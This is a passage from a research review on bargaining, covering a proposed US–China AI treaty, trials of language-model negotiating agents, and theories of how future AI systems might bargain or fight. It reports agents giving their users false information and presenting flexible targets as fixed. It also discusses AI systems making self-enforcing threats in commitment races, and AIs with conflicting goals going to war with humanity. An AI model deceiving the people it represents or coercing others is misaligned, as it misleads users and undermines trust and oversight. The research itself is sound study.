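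The governments have agreed where there was little to divide. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". An incident channel doesn't reduce anyone's lead either. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that it mainly requires each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both governments to agree on which ones warrant a call. We would expect this pattern if disputes over dividing the gains were blocking a deeper agreement, but also if verification were the obstacle, because neither arrangement depends much on it.

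A real slowdown in AI development would immediately raise the question of how to divide the gains. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would monitor any collection of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

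The limit on training would largely determine who gives up what. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the proposed limit would stop both countries from training new models on that scale. A much higher limit would bind only the developers with the largest training runs and leave the others free to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be able to change the thresholds during the negotiations, so the two sides could argue over them. Even an identical limit would affect the two countries differently. If American firms own most of the advanced chips, a ban on large training runs would keep more American chips than Chinese ones from being put to their most ambitious use.

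Scher and colleagues acknowledge some of these losses. They say the agreement would give up the American technological lead, among other things, and they expect it to impose costs on industry and financial markets. The coalition could offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or use economic sanctions as a harsher alternative. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and existing applications would remain available. But Scher and colleagues rely mainly on fear of catastrophe to persuade governments to join, and only secondarily on what each would receive.

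That reliance makes it doubtful whether a bargaining range exists now. A government that puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid it, but one that puts the chance at one in ten thousand should give up much less, and may find no division of the gains acceptable. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and that he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If he means this literally, a slowdown that made American companies lose their lead would, in his view, leave the United States worse off than no deal. But he might be saying it to get better terms, and his public remarks fit either reading.

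Each government may also expect its position to improve. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead and that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the Americans expect their lead to last and the Chinese expect to erase it, they will disagree about the terms of a fair freeze. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

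The United States and China each have something the other wants. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence is Nvidia's H200, and China wants an end to further restrictions. American industry needs minerals that China produces. But in the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, this time on the use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. This dispute is about trade and technology, and there is no public sign that either government has offered chips or minerals in exchange for slower AI development.

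No public evidence shows that Washington and Beijing both want a slowdown but can't agree on its terms. Scher and colleagues name two other obstacles. The parties don't trust each other, which is why inspection is such a large part of the plan, and the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if only the two leading countries halted, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition would have to bring in or restrain everyone else.

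Waiting could still make a deal harder to enforce. Today, training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors could in principle find and count them. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that the hardware will spread or that AI systems will begin to speed up AI research. If two governments spend those years arguing over terms, they may no longer be able to check each other's compliance by the time they agree.

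## Trials with today's AI negotiators

Researchers can repeat a negotiation between AI systems thousands of times, whereas governments negotiate a treaty only once. The researchers usually set each side's limit (the worst deal it should accept), as they do in laboratory experiments with people. Most of these trials use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Trading coloured chips

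*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, for nine turns in all. The other two players privately accept or decline each offer, and if both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

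Green chips work like money in this game. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both Ann and Bob, while a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 45 to Bob. Each red chip she trades to him creates a gain of 25 cents, and the number of green chips he gives her in return only affects how they split it. If Ann asks for one green chip per red chip, Bob refuses, because he would give up 50 cents for 45. If she offers two red chips for one green, she gains 10 cents and he gains 40.

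The 216 people in the study tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Swapping one red chip for one green benefits both players only if one values red above 50 cents and the other below, even though the swap looks fair. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one. Many of these offers would have left the models worse off, and the other players seldom refused. Groups of GPT-4o agents still captured about as much surplus as groups of people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro captured less.

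A cautious trader and a bold one can create the same total gain but keep different shares of it, and the total doesn't show the difference. Suppose each red chip traded creates 25 cents of gain. A cautious trader who offers one chip per turn on generous terms, and always finds a taker, creates 25 cents a turn but gives most of it away. A bold trader who tries to trade four chips per turn on demanding terms, and succeeds one time in four, creates the same amount on average.

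The purpose-built programs were bold. They estimated the other players' values, revised those estimates after every response, and made the offer with the highest expected gain for themselves. They received the most refusals but also captured the most surplus, 74% of the maximum in the simplest version of the game. A refused offer uses up a turn, but it also reveals something about the other players' values, which can lead to a better offer. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of bargaining costs.

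Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used the same game to test what happens when people can hand over the bargaining to AI. With a carefully designed prompt, groups of only Gemini 2.5 Flash agents captured about 60% of the possible surplus, compared with 54% for people playing without AI. Qian and colleagues had tried the same model with their own prompts, and it failed to make even basic profitable trades. A model's results can therefore depend heavily on its prompt.

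In the main experiment, 243 people played three games each in groups of three. In one game they could let the model act for them, in another it suggested moves, and in the third it commented on moves they had planned. Groups that could delegate captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible surplus than the earlier human groups. Groups that got only suggestions or comments did no better than people alone, because players often changed or ignored the model's suggestions and went back to cautious trades.

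The gain from delegation could be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues correct for three comparisons. The model also took more than ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which left people little time to consider its advice. Still, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser in future games, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

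### Few failed deals, but some bad ones

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) give the most detailed figures on how often models miss a worthwhile deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and can send messages with their offers. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

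In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Strongest models | Middle tier | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Reached a deal | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Share of possible surplus | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Deals that lost one side money | 0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |
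| Average number of rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |

Only 24 of these negotiations failed, a far lower rate than for used cars or eBay listings. But the game is also easier, because the instructions give both sides enough information to work out that some deal is worthwhile. In the theoretical benchmark that Liang and Xu use, rational bargainers would always reach one. The models lost about 1% of the possible surplus to failed deals, and nearly three times as much by agreeing on poor terms, such as the wrong quantity.

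The weaker models conceded too much. A buyer that expects to sell 40 units at $60 each can expect revenue of at most $2,400, so it loses money on average if it pays more. Every model was instructed to reject such contracts, yet 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a loss for one side. In about four fifths of the loss-making deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Nearly all of them involved the two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. These are failures to calculate or to follow instructions, and a simple profit check would catch them.

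Liang and Xu told each model how much value every round of delay would destroy. The models took about three rounds to agree, while rational bargainers would need 1.25 on average. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, pairs captured about three quarters of the possible surplus after subtracting the losses from delay. Across all settings, they captured about two thirds. These losses were hypothetical because a round of messages takes seconds, but they would be real if a manager had to approve each offer.

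*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models haggle over a price with a simulated opponent whose limit they couldn't see. The leading models again reached almost every available deal. The test also includes cases where no price suits both sides, because otherwise a model that accepted every offer would get a perfect score for reaching deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models haggle over real consumer products, and Liang and Xu cite it as a warning about erratic behaviour and losses.

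Some missed deals have nothing to do with bargaining. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tests nine small and medium-sized language models, a model forfeits a day's negotiation if it repeatedly fails to answer within 90 seconds. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, agents for customers and businesses first have to find each other, so a customer may miss a good purchase because the agent searched poorly.

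### Larger totals or larger shares

The table suggests that stronger models increase the total surplus, partly because they make fewer mistakes. When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one, the main change is in how they divide the surplus. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the total surplus was about the same as when each model bargained with its own copy. But GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus as seller, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48% in that role. Negotiations also lasted slightly longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller, about 2.5 rounds instead of 2.

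When models come from different companies, their strength is a poor guide to which will do better. When models bargained with their own copies, buyers took 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91%. A difference in skill can't explain this split, because the same model was on both sides. Qwen3-Max also did poorly as a seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the surplus.

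Despite these lopsided splits, all 1,440 negotiations between strong models from different companies ended in a deal, as did every negotiation between Qwen3-Max and itself. People in ultimatum games often refuse a share as low as 9%. If models don't refuse such shares, letting them negotiate could remove one cause of failed deals, as long as the people they represent accept the result.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which versions of the company's Claude model bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000. They had listed more than 500 items, but many of the unsold ones may have had no interested buyer, so the rate of missed deals can't be calculated from these figures.

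Two other versions randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. These price differences only moved money between employees. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus may have found worthwhile trades that Haiku would have missed, or won buyers who would otherwise have traded with someone else.

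The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the other employees did, at almost exactly the middle of a seven-point scale. People who don't know they got less have no reason to dispute the split. But these were colleagues selling things they no longer wanted, and a government would have experts to check how a treaty divides the gains.

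### Telling a model to bargain hard

Some Anthropic employees told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. The aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

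*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger sample, from a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu give its size as 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations. The organisers had GPT-4.5 rate how much each prompt emphasised dominance, from 0 to 100. When dominant agents reached a deal, they earned more points for themselves but created less value with the other side, so dominance had a bargaining cost even when talks succeeded. Dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes that Vaccaro and colleagues measured.

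Warmth, by contrast, was an important predictor of success. This doesn't prove that adding friendly words to a prompt would help, because entrants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways.

An owner can also make an agent bargain harder by telling it that it is patient. In Liang and Xu's game, buyers took 71% of the surplus when they were patient and the seller was not, and 40% when the reverse was true. Theory predicts 91% for the patient buyer and 13% for the impatient one, so both results were closer to an even split than predicted.

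An AI negotiator's owner can easily write "patient" into its prompt, however much the owner would actually lose from delay, so both owners may do it. When both sides were patient, talks took longest and about 11 of 540 negotiations failed, compared with 3 to 6 of 540 in each of the other settings. There were too few failures to be sure of the difference, but its direction fits theories in which patience prolongs a standoff.

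AI agents can also bargain harder without being explicitly told to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In half, both agents worked only from written instructions. In the other half, one agent could also consult the person it represented, a role played by another model.

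The side whose agent consulted a user earned about 14% more on average. The increase was 36% in a game about a single price and 26% in one about splitting $100. There was no significant increase in two games where both sides could gain by exchanging items they valued differently. Consulting a user seems to have helped agents claim a larger share rather than find better trades.

With a user present, agents made smaller concessions and more offers. They presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% without one. One user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Unlike Schelling's buyer, this agent could still back down. Presenting flexible preferences as fixed was only weakly related to what agents earned.

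Most of these games score a failed negotiation as zero for both sides, so the tougher approach can't have caused enough failures to cancel the gain for the side with the user. But the other side may have lost more than that side gained. Only one side had a user in these comparisons. If both did, both might present their targets as fixed, as the buyer and seller did in Schelling's crossing letters.

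Agents also gave their users false or unsupported information in 14% of the negotiations. The rate ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one case, an agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller had never said so. A user who relies on such reports can accept a poor deal or reject an offer that was never made.

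### Why agreement may come too easily

Language models may be unusually willing to compromise because companies usually train them to be helpful and pleasant. Qian and colleagues suggest that the generous offers in the chip game could come from training on cooperative conversations, though they didn't test this. A negotiator trained only to maximise its company's profit might behave more like their purpose-built programs, whose offers were refused far more often.

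The models also had little reason to hold out. In Liang and Xu's game, neither side had anything to fall back on, so any profitable contract was better than none. When the instructions left out the cost of delay, the models bargained for longer, as war-of-attrition theory would predict, but the ten-round limit left little room for a long standoff.

None of the agents in these trials could bind itself to a demand. *TERMS-Bench* restricts bluffing by requiring a negotiator's successive offers to move only towards the other side. The trials therefore can't test the theories in which two parties lose everything because each has made a commitment it can't break.

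Results for particular models can go out of date within months. GPT-4o was among the latest models when Qian and colleagues ran their experiment, and by October 2026 Pan and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6. Models that make fewer calculation errors will avoid some losses, but they may also hold out more effectively for a larger share.

Nearly all the figures here come from deals that need the consent of only two parties. Even in the three-player chip game, a player can trade with one opponent if the other refuses. None of these results measures what happens when every member of a large group has a veto, which is where theory predicts the heaviest losses.

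## Arguments about bargaining between powerful future AI systems

The agents in those trials could argue and make offers, but they couldn't prove their preferences or bind themselves to a demand. More powerful systems may be able to do both, and they may bargain over computing power, territory or peace terms instead of second-hand goods. Some writers expect such systems to settle almost everything by agreement, while others expect disputes over dividing the gains to become more dangerous. Neither side has data, since nobody can observe these systems yet.

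### Cheap haggling

The optimistic case begins with the claim that AI could lower the cost of negotiating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Obadia (2026) claims in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

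Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. The essay describes a possible future in which everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains with millions of others. If your child has asthma, your agent quotes a fee for any diesel truck to use your street, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the road. Ten thousand residents near a factory could instantly form a bargaining group, which today would take months of organising.

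Krier also considers people who hold out for more money. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these figures into a single offer to the developer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner gets the same price. Krier argues that a homeowner who exaggerated would gain nothing and might cause the deal to fail.

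Whether this works depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose nine homeowners would each accept $10,000, the tenth wants $30,000, and the project is worth $200,000 to the developer. The homeowners need only $120,000 in total, so a deal is worthwhile. But if all ten must get the same price, the developer has to pay $30,000 each, or $300,000 in total, and walks away. If the software instead paid each homeowner the figure they entered, everyone would have a reason to enter more than they would accept. Faster software doesn't remove this problem, which the village with the flood wall also had.

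Krier would also tax people on the price they name. At a rate of 1%, someone who blocked a project by valuing a house at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. Groups that veto a project would also have to compensate everyone made worse off by the veto. Krier accepts that both measures need a government. In his scheme, the state enforces the agents' contracts, and citizens decide collectively who starts with which rights. He also concedes that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Nuclear powers have no government above them to collect such a tax, and their disputes are often about who holds which rights to begin with.

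Easier haggling might not reduce the losses from stubbornness. In a simple war of attrition, the parties' combined losses from waiting equal, on average, the amount in dispute, however little they lose each day. Agents that lose almost nothing by arguing might therefore argue for longer. They would still save lawyers' fees and make many small deals that people now consider too much trouble. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that markets full of AI agents may be inefficient even if each user gains by having an agent, partly because some parties will still know more than others. They set superintelligent AI aside, so their argument applies more to ordinary markets than to the systems Bostrom had in mind.

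### Facts that both sides can check

AI might also reduce the harm from private information. The seller in the earlier example charged 50 cents because she couldn't tell what the buyer would pay. If the buyer were an AI system, it could let a program that the seller trusts examine its true limit and confirm only that the limit is below 50 cents.

A buyer that values the object at 40 cents would ask for this certificate. The seller would then know only that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 50 cents, and her best price would be 25 cents. The buyer would gain 15 cents and the seller 25, whereas without the certificate they made no deal. Buyers with values above 50 cents can't get the certificate, so they still pay 50. The average loss falls from a quarter of the possible gain to a sixteenth, and more precise certificates could reduce it further.

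Military secrets are harder to share. Japan couldn't prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without giving away its plan of attack. Two AI systems might solve this by jointly building a third, which would read both sides' secrets, report each side's chance of winning, and then delete itself. If each side's losses from a war would equal a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over, the bargaining range is 20 percentage points wide, so an error of a few points in the third system's estimate would still leave room for a deal.

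Such an inspection could also fail. A side with a secret weapon might refuse it, because even asking for better terms on the basis of a secret would prompt the enemy to start looking for it. Either side could show the inspector a decoy copy of its code. Methods of checking and faking may both improve, and it is hard to predict which will improve faster.

### Merging instead of trading

The most ambitious hope is that AI will make promises enforceable. Two rival governments might give control of some weapons to an AI system that follows fixed rules and punishes whichever side breaks the deal, though they would have to trust the system more than they trust each other.

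AI systems might also be able to avoid promises by merging. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008), a computer engineer, compared them to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, because they could create a third system to pursue the goals of both.

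A merged system needs to know how much weight to give each goal. One way is to have it maximise

w × u_A + (1 − w) × u_B

where u_A and u_B measure how well an outcome serves systems A and B, and w is the weight on A's goals. Suppose the two are dividing a fixed stock of resources, and each system's utility is the logarithm of its share, so that each extra unit matters less than the last. The merged system then gives A exactly the fraction w. If A and B each insist on a weight of 0.6, they are in the same position as Bostrom's two people with their dollar. Merging solves the enforcement problem but still requires them to agree on shares.

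### Dai's case that enforcement matters more

In his 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that AI systems would probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. A commenter called bargaining a big obstacle to human cooperation.

Dai asked for examples, because enforcement seemed to him the larger problem. Big companies suffer from shirking, infighting and red tape. Everyone in a company might be better off if these stopped, but nobody can enforce a deal to stop them. Academics often concentrate on publishing papers instead of working on the most important problems. Dai argued that this happens because a university can easily check whether someone has published a paper, but not whether they have worked on what matters most.

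The other writer offered three examples: two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. But he suggested that war happens only when the two sides don't share knowledge of who would win. If AI systems could establish that knowledge, they would skip the war and divide things according to its likely result.

Dai replied that this works only if they can enforce the deal. Suppose both sides know that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, let A take over B on any number but ten, and save $2 trillion between them. But if A loses the roll, its army would still have a 90% chance of winning a war, so it attacks anyway. B's chance of being conquered is then 90% from the roll plus 90% of the remaining 10%, or 99%.

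B may also be tempted to fight if it loses the roll. If control of B is worth $20 trillion to either country, a war is worth an average of $17 trillion to A and $1 trillion to B. B would therefore rather fight than hand everything over after losing the roll. Neither country would accept losing, so the roll would not settle the dispute.

A permanent split can be more stable than a die roll. If A takes territory worth $18 trillion and B keeps the other $2 trillion, each has $1 trillion more than it could expect from a war, so neither gains by attacking. This holds only as long as the split doesn't change their chances of winning. Dai also considered a deal in which B lets A take over and is compensated for giving up its 10% chance of winning. But once A was in control, it could take back the payment along with everything else B owned.

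Dai's examples show that some important failures of cooperation come from a lack of enforcement, but they don't show that most do. Courts could enforce an agreement on the oil fields, yet firms still spent years fighting over their shares. Dai thought easier enforcement would probably be enough to reduce coordination costs greatly. He also suggested that AI systems with direct access to their own utility functions could more easily apply a formal bargaining solution, such as Nash's. Bostrom's claim is compatible with most of this because it concerns the obstacles that remain once enforcement is easy.

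### The advantage of binding oneself first

Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might make monitoring and enforcement much cheaper while strategic bargaining remained costly. It could also change how agents bargain. People can bind themselves only imperfectly, as Schelling's union leaders did by making promises to their members, but an AI system might be able to make an unbreakable commitment and let others verify it.

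Suppose a deal can't go ahead without a certain agent. If this agent moves first, it can bind itself to reject any terms that give it less than 99% of the surplus. The others can verify this, so they know they must choose between 1% and nothing. To avoid this choice, they could bind themselves beforehand to refuse every unfair offer. If they publicised that commitment in time, nobody would gain by committing to a greedy demand, but the advantage would still lie with whoever committed first.

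If one agent has committed to demanding 99% and another to refusing anything unfair, they get nothing, or they fight. In the earlier demand game, where two modest demands lead to an even split, people who could ask for either 99 cents or one cent would each ask for 99 cents 98% of the time, so their demands would clash about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). A more compliant person would at least get something.

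Bostrom hoped that a norm of fairness would serve as a focal point for powerful AI systems, and that human preferences for fairness would help if people managed to pass their values on to AI. He didn't claim to know how these systems would bargain. His earlier paper on singletons described how a shared code might spread. Followers of the code would treat one another better than outsiders, so once enough agents had adopted it and could check who else followed it, the rest might gain by joining. The code would still have to specify what counts as a fair share.

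He also saw no clear reason why strategic bargaining would long delay an agreement that the parties were eventually going to reach. This makes sense for unbreakable commitments, which allow a deal at once if they are compatible and rule it out for good if they aren't. It is less convincing if each agent is merely waiting for the other to give in. In Fearon's model, the average delay in the earlier treaty example was ten years at a discount rate of 1%. An AI system that planned over thousands of years might have a discount rate of 0.1%, which would raise the average delay to a century.

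### Commitment races

If the agent that commits first gets the most, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that AI systems will therefore commit before they have thought carefully. He has in mind agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about how they came to face those options. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to credible threats unless they fear that doing so would hurt their reputation.

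In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. What each driver has seen matters more than who acted first. An agent gives in to commitments it knows about, so it may want to make its own before it learns about anyone else's, even though that is when it knows least about what it is committing to.

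Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. They meet years later and end up in an all-out war.

Two reasonable bargaining rules can conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob, two AI systems, are dividing 100 units of computing power. Alice can use all 100, but Bob can use no more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of the most it can use, or about 67 units for Alice and 33 for Bob. If Alice follows the second rule and Bob the first, their demands add up to 117 units. Each asks only for its fair share under its own rule, but the other sees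 that demand as bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that an AI system may have to commit before it is intelligent enough, or wise in the right way, to see such a disaster coming, because waiting lets others commit first. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

Kokotajlo also discusses why AI systems might behave worse than people, who seldom carry out devastating threats. A person who decides to spend their life seeking revenge can't be sure of following through, but an AI system might be able to make sure by changing its own code. Others might be able to verify the change, which would make the threat more credible. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may expect to meet few others who would remember how they behaved. He adds that people do fight and make brutal threats, especially where there is no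 government.

He labelled his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and wasn't certain the problem was big, although in September 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about. His argument is weakest in requiring the slower agent to learn of the other's commitment and give in. An agent that refuses to learn of the commitment can't be influenced by it, but if both agents refuse to learn of each other's commitments, they may make demands that clash.

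### DiGiovanni's model

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) examines an agent's decision whether to look at information about the other agent. Agents in the model can make conditional commitments, so they don't have to choose between a rigid demand and surrender. Each one eventually commits to a program, a set of rules that determines what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. These rules can depend on the other agent's program.

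The model has two phases. In the first, Alice and Bob can commit to a program or to limits on the program they will choose later. They can open or close channels for learning about each other's commitments. They can also prepare, for example by thinking more or by finding better ways to prove that a commitment is genuine. The second phase begins when both know which program the other has chosen. The programs then make demands, and Alice and Bob either divide the resource or follow their plans for a failed negotiation, which may include fighting.

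DiGiovanni gives a simple example of a program for Alice. If she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept whatever she demanded, she demands everything. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. The result depends on what Bob has chosen:

| Bob's program | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept any offer | Alice gets everything |
| Always demand half | Each gets half |
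| Accept no less than 70% | They fight |

Alice's program adapts to Bob's and can still end in a fight. A cleverer program could not always avoid this, and Bob cannot always solve the problem by finding out what Alice will do before he decides. In a second post, DiGiovanni considers three ways Bob might try to ensure their demands are compatible, and explains why each can fail.

Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both she and Bob trust. Bob could avoid a clash by reading it before choosing his own. But Alice may have expected this. An agent that reads her program first probably intends to adapt to it, so she has a reason to make the program demand more from anyone who has read it. If her program can't detect whether Bob has read it, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he does.

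Suppose Bob expects to get 30 units if he looks. If he doesn't look and demands 50, he thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice's program will accept, and otherwise they both get nothing. Not looking gives him 40 units on average, so he accepts a 20% risk of getting nothing. He would do the same at any chance of acceptance above 60%. If a clash led to a fight that cost him 20 units, the chance would have to be above about 71%.

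Alice also loses when they clash, so she might prefer to offer Bob half as a reward for looking. But Bob would discover this offer only by looking, which he is afraid to do. If Alice had a reputation for rewarding agents who look, that could reassure him beforehand. DiGiovanni's model leaves reputation out because it covers only two agents at a time.

Bob could instead choose a program without looking, and have it lower its demand if it would clash with Alice's. Suppose his program demands 60 units but settles for 40 in case of a clash. Alice then has a reason to write a program that demands 60 from any program with this feature. If both of them include the feature, both demands drop to 40 and 20 units remain unclaimed. Bob may therefore prefer a program that never backs down. (Some kinds of conditional commitment, including the safe Pareto improvements that DiGiovanni favours, aim to make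 a clash less harmful without inviting higher demands.)

The third possibility is that Alice and Bob think so alike that each can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. If Bob decides to ask for a fair share, he can expect Alice to do the same. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a theory of how to make decisions and still reason differently in practice. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. In the example with Nash's solution, Alice and Bob could both decide to ask for a fair share and still demand 117 units between them.

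DiGiovanni concludes only that compatible demands aren't guaranteed, not that conflict is inevitable or that rational agents have to risk it. He doesn't estimate how often demands would clash, and the 80% above could just as well be 99%. The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. He doesn't expect changing these two assumptions to alter what the model implies about the most promising ways to prevent conflict.

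### Why intelligent agents might still misjudge each other

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which every party's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. Two agents that both demand 60 units are not in equilibrium, since either could do better by asking for 40. Highly intelligent agents would avoid the problem DiGiovanni describes if they always reached an equilibrium that wasted nothing. But an agent can't be sure of making the best reply without accurate beliefs about the other's program, and in his model it may not want to acquire them.

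One objection is that the agents could learn from each other's past behaviour. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, players who repeat the same game many times can learn enough to reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may be a poor guide to the case that matters. If Bob has conceded in a hundred disputes over advertising contracts, he may have done so because he expected his opponents to be stubborn, and he may have changed his mind about them since. Alice can't easily tell what he will do when they divide a planet's resources and no court has authority over them.

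Another objection is that rational agents should be able to predict each other by asking what they themselves would do. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several groups of rational agents, each with its own style of reasoning, whose members could accurately predict each other but not outsiders. Today's language models offer some support for this. When models bargained with their own copies, the shares they settled on differed greatly from one company's models to another's. But strong models from different companies reached a deal every time. They had no way to make binding commitments, so they could adjust when their expectations were wrong.

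Another possible defence of the equilibrium approach is that it predicts real behaviour well. DiGiovanni points out that people often depart from equilibrium even in simple games. Rejected offers in ultimatum games are one example, at least if players care only about money. He adds that AI systems would choose from a much larger range of strategies. He would instead ask what each agent could plausibly believe about the others and which choice would look best to it given those beliefs. This seems a more realistic starting point, but it makes predictions harder, because almost any demand is sensible for an agent with the right beliefs.

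### When one side is human

People can't rewrite themselves or let others inspect their minds, so a conflict between humans and AI systems would lack much of the technology that optimists rely on. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to this case, considering AI systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are about as powerful as humanity. Vastly more powerful systems would have no need to bargain with us.

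The two sides might disagree widely about who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, humans think they have a 90% chance of victory, and the AI systems put their own chance at 50%. Humans then want at least 72% of the resources (0.9 × 80) and the AI systems at least 40% (0.5 × 80), so no division satisfies both. In a war this destructive, that is true whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

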